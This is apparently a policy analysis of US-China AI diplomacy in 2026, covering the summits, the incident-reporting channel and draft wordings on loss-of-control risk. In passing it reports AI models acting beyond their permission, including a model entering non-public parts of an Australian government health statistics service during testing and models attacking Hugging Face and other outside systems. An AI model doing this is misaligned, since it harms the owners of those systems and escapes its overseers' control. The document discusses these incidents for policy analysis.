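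The November essay also harshly criticizes American policy, though it refers only to "certain countries". It accuses them of stretching national security to cover AI, repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls, and forming small clubs that exclude developing countries. It says this has made it harder to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. The essay thus acknowledges the danger while also making the containment argument and blaming Washington for the lack of joint action.

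The essay urges governments to set safety red lines, to build the systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response that Xi had called for, and to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. Like Amodei, the author thinks AI is advancing faster than people's ability to govern it. Amodei would slow the technology, while the author would speed up governance, partly by using AI to find risks and vulnerabilities.

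Its advice on diplomacy is even milder. It recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. That may be a sensible way for suspicious governments to begin, but it would postpone talks on the danger the essay calls most alarming, during what it describes as a period of very rapid change.

On November 27 Qiushi's website republished the opening part of the essay as a separate article, without the criticism of Washington's export controls or the proposed remedies. The editors kept the sentence about human survival, which they had eleven days to drop if someone senior had objected.

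The essay presents the survival threat as a possibility. It is as strong a statement as the 2025 framework and appeared in a much more authoritative place. But its named author has no stated office, and it is neither a speech by Xi nor a decision of the leadership, so it falls short of the Chinese leadership saying in its own name that AI could cause a catastrophe.

According to *Trump on superintelligence* (Thibodeau, 2026), Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Thibodeau, who collected Chinese and foreign reactions in that post, noted that readers might also take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers understood *zhineng baofa*, the phrase for "intelligence explosion", more loosely as a burst of progress. Read that way, the sentence is less clearly about AI that rapidly improves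 itself, though it still refers to human survival.

Thibodeau also reports that Chinese laboratories are discussing self-improving AI openly. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI improving itself "a very plain idea". By the end of November there was no sign that the party's leaders had restrained such work, as they might have been expected to do if they had taken the essay as an instruction. The essay is therefore better evidence of what the party will allow people to say than of what it will ask companies to do.

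### Safety talks and chips

American skeptics make the opposite accusation, that Beijing treats AI cooperation as a way to catch up and so could trade promises about safety for American chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026) takes this view and recommends narrow talks alongside a campaign of "maximum pressure", with tighter export controls to widen America's lead and remove China's leverage.

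Beijing's record gives this some support. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation turned quickly from runaway AI to export controls. The Qiushi essay suggests that American controls have hurt cooperation on risk, which implies that relaxing them would help. If Washington relaxed chip controls in return for a statement about human control, it would give up something concrete for words that Beijing could interpret as it liked.

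Other Chinese proposals are much more modest. Neither of the two conditions in the Yuyuan Tantian post, as reported in English, is a demand for chips. Xiao suggests that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. *New Space for China-US AI Cooperation* (Zhang Rui, 2026), a commentary for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, proposes that both countries keep strict limits on advanced chip design and military AI while cooperating on safety and crisis communication. None of these proposals binds the Chinese government, but they show that safety talks need not depend on a deal over chips.

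A Chinese official who read the advice to apply maximum pressure would find an American think tank recommending safety talks and a deliberate effort to widen America's lead as parts of one strategy, which is what Beijing says it fears. Tighter controls may still be worth having for other reasons, but linking them to safety makes any American warning about catastrophe less persuasive in Beijing.

Thorbecke argues for keeping catastrophic risks separate from chips and tariffs in negotiations, so that neither government can trade chip access or tariff relief for safety promises. This would directly address the American worry but only partly address the Chinese one, because Washington could still restrict chips outside the talks and use Beijing's admissions in safety meetings against it in chip disputes.

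Washington's own controls also make it look less likely that its safety policy is mainly meant to contain China. In June 2026 the administration disrupted two American companies and left Chinese open models alone, even though it had considered acting against them. American technology companies had objected, so the restraint may owe more to lobbying than to fairness. But a government using safety mainly to hold back China probably would not have started with Anthropic.

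Chinese officials also have an interest in American restraint. The Center for American Progress thinks they probably see a rushed American model as the most likely source of an uncontrollable AI, since they believe they have firm control over their own laboratories. If they refused to discuss frontier risks, they would lose a chance to ask what America was doing about its own companies. According to Xiao, Hugging Face contained the July attack with help from one of Zhipu's open-source models. Beijing could therefore defend open models on safety grounds.

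Beijing has weakened its own position on who writes the rules. Xiao wrote in early September that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives for the renewed dialogue, and that this left the United States to propose many of the items. In October CCTV News suggested starting with a shared classification of AI risks, including what would count as a serious loss of control. If Beijing proposed a definition, Washington would find it harder to impose its own, but Beijing would first have to say which AI failures it considers catastrophic.

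## May–December 2026: what the two governments said together

Xi and Trump met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they published nothing jointly about what might go wrong.

| Summit | In both governments' texts | In one government's text only | In spoken remarks only |
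|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 13–15 | Nothing on AI | China: the leaders agreed to an AI dialogue | Bessent: a "protocol" to keep powerful models from nonstate actors |
| Washington, September 23–25 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange around November, and an incident channel | US: the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence". China: AI must stay under human control, and the two countries should jointly prevent misuse | Nothing further that either side called agreed |
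| Shenzhen, November 19 | No shared AI commitment is known | China: both countries should prevent AI risks and keep AI always under human control | Trump: "joint guardrails" are needed. Bessent: humans must take part in military decisions |

### Beijing in May

American officials seem to have gone to Beijing with a fairly serious agenda. According to The Wire China, US media reported that the planned AI topics were unexpected behavior by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and nonstate actors misusing open-source tools. The first topic is close to loss of control.

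The day before the leaders met, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called for talks in which both sides would agree that the most extreme risks are real (*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, 2026). He thought such talks had become possible since Geneva because China was investing more in safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's.

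The White House fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It covers Iran, North Korea, two new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft, which American poultry China will import, and Chinese purchases of at least $17 billion a year in American farm goods.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the public about the AI talks. On May 19, two days after the date on the fact sheet, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in answer to a question that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* (2026) noted that Guo was confirming what Bessent had already said.

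The White House may have left AI out of the fact sheet because the sheet's full title promises results for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry", and a plan to hold a meeting is not much of a result. It may instead have feared helping people who wanted regulation. That is plausible, since Trump withdrew a draft order on testing frontier models that same week, but it is only an inference. The September summit favors the first explanation, because the White House then announced talks on AI "risks" even though Trump had just called the main risk a hoax.

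On the scale of official statements, Guo's remark belongs at the bottom.

### Trade negotiators take over

In 2024 the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation to the AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China treated those talks as a way to stabilize the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. In 2026 the officials who negotiate tariffs took over the work, according to a Reuters report cited in a Fudan University commentary. The commentary predicted that the dialogue would lean toward trade issues, including export controls.

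The two governments held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, shortly before Xi's visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a spokesman for China's commerce ministry described the session as part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. He mentioned the AI talks in one sentence, after discussing tariff cuts and the trade and investment boards.

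The arrangement is practical because, as the Fudan commentary points out, the trade teams already meet often and have a fairly stable way of communicating, whereas a new body of AI specialists would have had to start from nothing. But it puts AI safety on the same agenda as chips. Singer had warned against any deal that eased American chip controls in return for Chinese safety promises, and negotiators who usually trade concessions might find such a deal natural. The arrangement may also help explain why the summit texts contain so little about what AI could do, since trade officials are good at agreeing on a schedule but have no particular reason to describe a machine escaping human control.

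### Washington in September

By the time Xi arrived, the subject would have been hard to avoid. An Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest, the heads of the leading American AI labs had called for a slowdown, and on September 23 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI's risks.

The next morning Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", as The Business Times reported. Xi then said in public that AI must always be under human control. In the private talks, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he repeated the point and proposed that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". In the same passage he said they should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", a polite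 version of Beijing's complaint about containment.

The two governments' lists of outcomes show more coordination than these remarks suggest. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both AI passages in full, and they match almost phrase for phrase. Each government announces, in the same order, a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", the next exchange, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Negotiators almost certainly worked from a common draft.

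The two governments' texts differ in two ways. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and the Chinese government wrote "in November". Wherever the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, the Chinese text has "AI".

The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new name, "super intelligence". Trump had come up with it after complaining on social media that he disliked the word AI. If Xi did agree in conversation, his officials did not follow through. They may have seen no reason to rename a technology that already has a settled Chinese term. They may also have been wary because researchers use "super intelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability. By joining a dialogue with that name, Beijing might have appeared to accept that such machines were coming and that Washington, whose companies were closest to building them, had set the subject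 of the talks. This second explanation fits Beijing's fear of containment, but the evidence for it is indirect.

The name causes a different problem for Americans. As the administration uses it, "risks related to SI" could mean chatbots giving bad medical advice. A reader who knows only the researchers' meaning of "SI" could take the White House's vague phrase as a much stronger acknowledgment than it is.

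Neither government's AI passage mentions human control. The American omission plausibly reflects the fear of regulation. Promising that people would stay in control of AI would have invited questions about what Trump was doing to ensure it, and he had just told the public there was nothing to worry about. Beijing included Xi's words on human control in its summary of what he said, which needed nobody's consent, but not in its list of what the two sides had agreed. So either the Chinese negotiators did not ask for the phrase or the Americans refused it.

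Xi's language was also weaker than it had been two months earlier. In Shanghai in July he had asked for measures to prevent loss of control, the third level of the scale. At the White House he spoke of keeping control, the second level, and did not mention losing it. Perhaps he did not want Washington to be able to quote him. But official Chinese summaries often omit details, as the summary of his January speech to the Politburo did, so he may have said more than his government published.

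The text the two governments shared is near the bottom of the scale.

### What the incident channel is for

The incident-reporting channel is the most concrete result of the three summits. In a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said it would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the wider dialogue was meant to protect both countries from risks and prevent misunderstandings between them.

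A warning of this kind would be useful if, for example, an American company's model broke out of a test and began attacking Chinese servers. Chinese officers would see the attack coming from American machines and might reasonably conclude that the US government had ordered it. A quick call could persuade them that it was an accident, if they believed the caller.

By mid-November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who compared the idea in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. LaRoche argued that without shared criteria for giving notice, or a common understanding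 of how to respond, one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

One case shows how hard it is to set the threshold for what the two governments should report to each other. OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Washington had little obvious reason to tell Beijing, since no Chinese system was involved and the harm was slight. But the same behavior by a stronger model could be an early sign of something much worse, and Chinese laboratories might be about to see it too. A channel limited to attacks on each other's networks would miss such cases, while one that covered every unexpected act by a model could produce more reports than anyone would read.

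Companies would also have to tell their own governments first. The closest American rules are state laws, and California's may not require a report when a model escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone.

Setting up the channel is an action, as the fifth level of the scale requires, but that level also assumes that the government has said what the danger is. Both governments prepared for AI emergencies serious enough to need a call between capitals, and neither described one. Each could accept the telephone line because it did not slow any company down, require Beijing to let anyone inspect a model, or require the White House to support a rule.

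### Trump's tone between the summits

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). Three weeks earlier he had publicly called the alarm over AI a hoax. The task force suggests that he saw at least some merit in the warnings, though it doesn't prove that he had changed his mind.

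The choice of Clayton fits the administration's habits. In June it had treated dangerous models as a matter for the NSA and export officials, and it then gave the broader question to the head of the intelligence agencies. Those agencies are well placed to learn what Chinese laboratories are doing, but they have much less experience judging whether an American company's model will obey its developers, and they do most of their work in secret.

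In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). This was much softer than the "hoax" posts, and it turned the race with China from a reason to refuse guardrails into a condition for accepting them. But the day before those posts he had told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails", so his November position looks more like a return to that remark than a change of mind.

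On November 19, in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. Newspapers had drawn a similar contrast between the two men in September.

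Yet on the same trip Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

These two statements can be reconciled. Trump's condition for guardrails was that they not put America far behind China. A guardrail that binds both countries meets that condition, while a rule that binds only American companies may not. A private understanding with Xi also leaves Trump free to interpret or drop it, which a regulation would not. He showed the same preference for his own discretion in June, when he imposed controls on Anthropic after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing power. An understanding between two presidents is also consistent with the warning by his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, against letting dialogue drift toward global governance, since it gives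 no role to an international body.

None of these remarks mentions catastrophe or loss of control. "Bad elements" could mean scams or deepfakes. "Guardrails" is stronger than a general call for beneficial AI because it implies a danger, but Trump did not say what the danger was. His remarks had risen from below the bottom of the scale to about the first level.

### Shenzhen in November

The Shenzhen meeting took place under worse conditions than the one in Washington. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. On the same day, Qiushi published its warning about human survival, along with its complaint about American export controls.

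According to China's published account, Xi again asked that both countries prevent AI risks and keep AI always under human control. The American account comes mostly from spoken remarks by Trump and Bessent. Trump spoke of joint guardrails, and he and the Chinese government may have been describing the same few minutes of conversation.

Bessent went further on CNBC the next day. He said one of the trip's major achievements was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

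His description varied within one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Under the first version, a person would have to approve a drone's choice of target. Under the last, a commander could order an offensive and leave every target in it to machines. The differences matter to a navy or a drone manufacturer, and the two governments would have had to choose one version for a signed text.

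Neither government put the pledge in writing, and the race argument explains this better than the fear of justifying domestic regulation. Both militaries are developing autonomous weapons and neither wants to give up an advantage on trust, while a pledge about armed forces puts no duty on companies. Beijing's general distrust of American proposals may also have mattered. The much narrower 2024 statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, so a broader one was unlikely to emerge from a single meeting. These explanations are all inferences, and the leaders may only have exchanged agreeable remarks that Bessent then described as an agreement.

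If both governments adopted Bessent's words, they would be promising human control only in warfare, a promise at the second level of the scale. Bessent saw no conflict between the pledge and the race. He said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

### The November session

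It is unclear whether the second session of the dialogue, which both governments had promised for November, took place. As of November 17, they had not announced a date. Reuters' account of Bessent's interview after Shenzhen covers the military understanding, chip restrictions and a "robust discussion" on trade, but includes nothing about an AI session or progress on the incident channel.

The incident channel still had no public rules, so a missed or unproductive meeting would matter. According to EconoTimes, Bessent had expected it to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither. Pre-release checks would have been a striking topic for an administration that calls its own testing framework voluntary and keeps its contents secret.

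There are innocent explanations. The officials may have met quietly, or the governments may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange. Trade officials had also been busy with the tariff truce, which the two countries left for Trump and Xi's fourth meeting, due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Did the summits avoid the subject?

Critics can point out that the two leaders met three times in six months, in a year when AI models attacked outside systems on their own, and never jointly said that people might lose control of AI. In May, Singer had asked for a conversation in which both sides agreed that the most extreme risks were real. The summits did not meet that standard, at least in public.

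Analysts interviewed after the September meeting mostly doubted that more was possible. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which she thought made aggressive joint action very difficult.

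Defenders reply that governments this suspicious of each other need a way to talk before they can agree on anything difficult. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the Washington summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts valued its new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

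This reply was convincing in May, when the two governments had not held official talks on AI for two years. A joint statement would have come from officials who had never discussed what they meant by catastrophe. The reply was still reasonable in September but weaker by late November, because the channel that was supposed to come first had no public definition of an incident and no known staff.

LaRoche's criticism is largely that the governments set up a way to warn each other before deciding what deserves a warning. A hotline for accidents works better if both sides already agree on what kind of accident they fear. To reach that agreement, officials would have to write down at least a few examples, such as a model that copies itself to outside computers or attacks a network without orders. They could avoid the word "catastrophe", but they would still be describing loss of control in a text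 both governments had approved.

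## Wordings meant to suit both capitals

Americans fear that a joint text about AI risk would justify regulation or make them lose the AI race, and Chinese officials fear that it would slow development or give Washington grounds for containment. Officials and policy experts have suggested at least six ways of phrasing the risk to avoid raising some of these fears.

### Human control

The easiest phrase to sign is that AI should always remain under human control, because everyone wants that. Beijing has used it since 2021, so Chinese officials have no reason to see it as an American trap, and it does not slow any Chinese company. Americans who fear regulation can accept it most easily when it applies to armed forces, because it then puts no duty on business. After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also tried to reassure people worried about the race, saying the military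 understanding had "nothing to do with competition" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

The phrase does not specify what might take control away from people or define control. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), compiled by American experts in an unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University, sets three conditions for "meaningful human control" of a weapon: the operator must make an informed, conscious decision; the operator must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure that the action is lawful; and the weapon must be designed and tested, and the operator trained, so that control is effective. An officer who approves forty machine-chosen targets in an hour without checking any is "involved", as Bessent's wording requires, but fails the first two conditions.

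Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to build on the 2024 statement that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In the essay collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he suggests asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle, and later extending it to other strategic weapons. He also wants the two countries to divide nuclear systems into deployment and decision steps and look for the risks at each one. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. His proposals would make the principle much more precise, but only for weapons.

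### Non-state actors

Bessent describes the goal as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. In this wording, the danger comes from terrorists and criminals, whom neither government wants to defend. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, explains that the approach is appealing because it restricts outsiders' access to dangerous capabilities without requiring either country to limit its own AI. Americans can treat the matter as counterterrorism, which does not require a new regulator. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua considers this the most promising area for early cooperation and suggests voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both sides consider unacceptable.

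The phrase leaves out governments' own use of AI and models that act without anyone's orders. Beijing's preferred wording is broader. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), the Chinese account of the September talks refers to preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI. That wording could cover an American intelligence agency as well as a criminal gang.

The two sides disagree over how to keep models away from these people. Zheng points out that nuclear nonproliferation relied on controlling scarce materials, whereas AI is cheap and easy to copy, and most leading Chinese models are open. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests to make bioweapons. Taken literally, Bessent's phrase would require Beijing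 to stop releasing such models openly. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor to the Brookings essays, rules this out by insisting that cooperation be compatible with development needs and avoid "broad limitations on capability diffusion".

Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes a compromise in which both countries would agree on what models must refuse to help with, so that criminals could not choose the laxer country's products. This would work fairly well for chatbots that companies run themselves, but less well for open models, because users can modify those to remove the refusals.

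### Genuine security threats

In August 2026, an account linked to Chinese state television asked both sides to agree on what separates genuine security threats from technological competition, Bloomberg reported. Such an agreement would ease Beijing's fear of containment. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had made a similar demand in May, writing that China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk frameworks that the United States defined alone, AI Safety in China reported. Americans might like the distinction too, since anything classed as competition would need no safety rule.

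The phrase leaves the threat undefined. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to start with a deliberately narrow definition that they could expand over time. A model that breaks into outside computers during testing might be a good first entry, because no company gains a commercial advantage from it. But the think tank would define a threat as something that requires steps to slow frontier development, which would revive both the American fear of regulation and the race argument.

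Washington has used a similar device. At a G20 meeting of innovation ministers in North Carolina in September, it introduced the "Carolina Principles", under which governments would "reserve new regulation for novel consideration". The Center for American Progress thinks "novel" could leave room for problems of controlling AI. That is a generous reading, because a White House official had said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026). The G20, which includes China, then agreed on principles for emerging technologies that aim to speed up innovation, investment and growth (IANS, *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles*, 2026). The two governments could evidently agree on a text about technology when it was mainly about growth.

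### Reliability and testing

In a July 2026 Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander proposed that the two governments treat AI risks as engineering problems. The risks they list include hacking, help with weapons, and "reliability challenges" such as invented facts, defective code and bad recommendations that could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. Technical officials would compare ways of testing for these problems, including red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

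The two men would keep chip controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models off the agenda, so that Beijing would not have to fear containment and neither side could trade safety for chips. They also insist that the talks are not a negotiation, so no official would have to promise a rule or a slowdown. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials are discussing safeguards that Trump rejects in public, so it helps that such meetings attract little attention.

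Some evidence suggests that the two countries see these problems similarly. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents in their original languages. They found at least moderate overlap on every major risk category they tracked except privacy, and they list reliability and transparency among the areas of common concern. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and one of their main American sources was the Biden order that Trump later revoked, so the overlap between the two governments, as opposed to their companies, may now be smaller.

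Reliability is also a poor term for loss of control. An unreliable model does its task badly, but the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were disturbingly good at what they did. MacCarthy and Schonander mention techniques that keep models "within safe environments", but they list them among the remedies, so officials could compare ways of confining a model without ever saying that one might escape.

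### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes an approach that needs no common text. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would make its own AI safer because it believes its security requires this, whatever the other does. Officials and experts would also share some information about threats and tests, such as tests of whether a model can evade its operator.

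Sharing tests could help a rival build stronger models, so Sheehan would weigh that risk against the gain in safety. He thinks Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

Sheehan's approach does not depend on trust. American officials cannot simply believe a Chinese delegation that says it takes a risk "very seriously", but in a long discussion they can usually tell whether the delegation has thought hard about it. He would walk away if Chinese officials were interested only in trading safety for chips.

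Neither side has to accept the other's definitions, which avoids much of the fear of containment. The fear of regulation remains, because Sheehan expects the most important decisions to come from within each country. He even suggests Americans could learn from how China registers and tests models, though he rejects its censorship. Someone who opposes all federal safety rules might prefer a vague communiqué to this approach.

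Sheehan's approach does without joint acknowledgment, at least at first. It also provides no remedy if one government does much less than the other. He concedes that it may not be enough, and says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly.

### Naming loss of control

Other Americans think the governments should simply name the danger. In April 2026 Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, went to Shanghai and Beijing with Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren to talk about AI systems too autonomous and capable for people to oversee and correct. In their account, *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), they write that common cause on such risks "is not a concession". Two of them had worked on the American side of the rivalry, Kelly for the National Security Council and Beall for the Pentagon.

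They also cite a Wall Street Journal profile of Bessent that described a standing effort inside the administration to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems. If the profile was right, officials were already working on a danger that they did not name in their public statements.

The Center for American Progress asked Trump and Xi to issue a joint statement in September affirming their concern about misalignment and loss of control. It argued that important groups might not take up the idea of pacing until one of the governments called it a priority or at least a possibility. It also thought Beijing had its own reason to agree, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule.

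This wording is open to all four objections. Its supporters argue that the danger justifies accepting these drawbacks. But their proposed statement would have committed the presidents only to a dialogue about possible efforts to pace AI.

By early December 2026 official use of the six wordings looked like this:

| Wording | United States | China | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Biden on nuclear weapons; Bessent, in an interview, on military decisions | Xi, repeatedly | On nuclear weapons only, in 2024 |
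| Non-state actors | Bessent, since May 2026 | Xi speaks of "misuse and abuse"; the chair's statement at the July 2026 World AI Conference named terrorists | No |
| Genuine security threat | No known use | Only the account linked to state television | No |
| Reliability and testing | Bessent, on checks before release | The 2025 safety framework | No |
| Safety in parallel | No known use | No known use | Needs no common text |
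| Loss of control | No known statement by Trump or his cabinet | Xi, in July 2026 | In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, with other countries |

### Two negotiators edit one sentence

Suppose that a mediator hands both delegations this draft:

> The United States and China recognize that people could lose control of frontier AI systems, with catastrophic results, and will act together to prevent this.

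An American negotiator who fears regulation would cut "lose control" from a draft statement first, because the term already has legal force. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, note that loss of control appears in California's SB 53, in a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, all of which include obligations for developers. If the president signed a statement containing the phrase, supporters of the Senate bill would immediately cite it in the bill's favor.

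"Catastrophic" would go for the same reason. "Act together" would become "exchange views", so that nobody could accuse the president of promising to slow down. The negotiator would also replace "frontier AI systems" with "super intelligence", the White House's preferred term. The American version might read:

> The United States and China recognize that non-state actors could misuse super intelligence, and will exchange views on how to prevent this.

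A Chinese negotiator could keep loss of control, since Xi has used the phrase, but would probably present it as something governments are already preventing. "Frontier" would go because it singles out the most advanced models, which Beijing suspects Washington of wanting to restrict. The negotiator would then add protective language. In August 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China "always puts equal emphasis on development and security". An article in China-US Focus supplies two more standard phrases, "mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit" and opposition to technological blockades, which in practice means American chip controls. The Chinese version might read:

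> On the basis of mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit, China and the United States will put equal emphasis on the development and security of AI, forestall loss of control, and oppose technological blockades.

The American could not sign a sentence that condemned American export controls, and would still object to "loss of control". The Chinese negotiator would refuse "super intelligence" and would want "misuse" to cover states as well as terrorists. After both had finished, they might be left with this:

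> The United States and China will exchange views on the risks of AI, including its misuse.

The edited draft is close to what the governments published in September, when they agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits". This is partly because the edits come from things the two governments had already said or done. The two negotiators weaken the draft in different ways: the American removes the mention of danger, while the Chinese negotiator keeps it but adds conditions that no American negotiator could accept.

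Translation would cause trouble even if the original draft were kept. The Chinese text would use *shikong*, which Tsinghua CISS defines broadly enough to include faulty chatbots, while the Brookings glossary requires that humans be "unable to direct or oversee" the system. The Chinese government could therefore claim to be acting on the promise by fixing chatbots.

Definitions of "catastrophic" vary even more. The Brookings glossary defines a catastrophic event as one that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's people or make at least half its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. In the United States, 20 percent is about 68 million people. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

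A better draft might describe an event and leave out both terms:

> Each government will promptly tell the other if an AI system in its country acts without human direction and breaks into computers in the other country.

To suit the American negotiator, the wording would set no conditions on releasing models and leave out any mention of catastrophe that could be quoted in Congress. To suit the Chinese negotiator, it would also leave out chips and open models. Both governments have already agreed to a channel for reporting incidents. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, says that China's frameworks and California's SB 53 also require companies to report serious incidents, though SB 53 is only a state law.

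Some resistance would remain. Washington might dislike having to collect such reports from companies, and Beijing might not want to admit that a Chinese model had misbehaved. But unlike the September text, the sentence treats loss of control as something that could happen in either country. It still doesn't mention how bad the result could be.

### Is a vague text worth having?

Critics of vague wording say that a signature is uninformative if each government can read its own meaning into the sentence it signs. One test is whether someone who thought the danger was a hoax could sign it. The phrase "risks and benefits" fails, since Trump's White House announced talks on AI "risks and benefits" eleven days after his "hoax" posts. The human control phrase also fails, because someone who thinks AI could never escape control can easily promise that it won't.

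Even supporters of these texts admit that they are thin. Zheng wants to build on the 2024 nuclear statement but calls it "largely symbolic". Nine days after the Shenzhen summit, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Vague wording can also do harm. If American officers believed China had promised that a person would approve every target, but Chinese officers thought they had promised only that a commander would approve each operation, ordinary Chinese behavior in a crisis would look like cheating to the Americans.

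The usual reply is that governments can make a vague text specific later. Sun's plan for the nuclear statement sets out this approach in detail. According to a commentary from Fudan University, the May summit was valuable for a shared understanding of "bottom lines" and continued dialogue, rather than for immediate breakthroughs. Qi thinks small, limited projects build trust better than declarations do. This makes sense, since officials can hardly define a danger they have never discussed with each other.

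The evidence for this reply is limited. China's safety framework did lead quickly to draft technical standards, but those came from bodies whose job was to write them, and nobody has had that job for the texts the two governments share. Two years after the nuclear statement, its only known extension, to military decisions in general, rested on Bessent's spoken account.

The Bletchley Declaration is a worse precedent, because the language both governments would accept became vaguer over time. In 2023 both signed the declaration, which, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, acknowledged potential catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. By September 2026 they could agree only on the phrase "risks and benefits".

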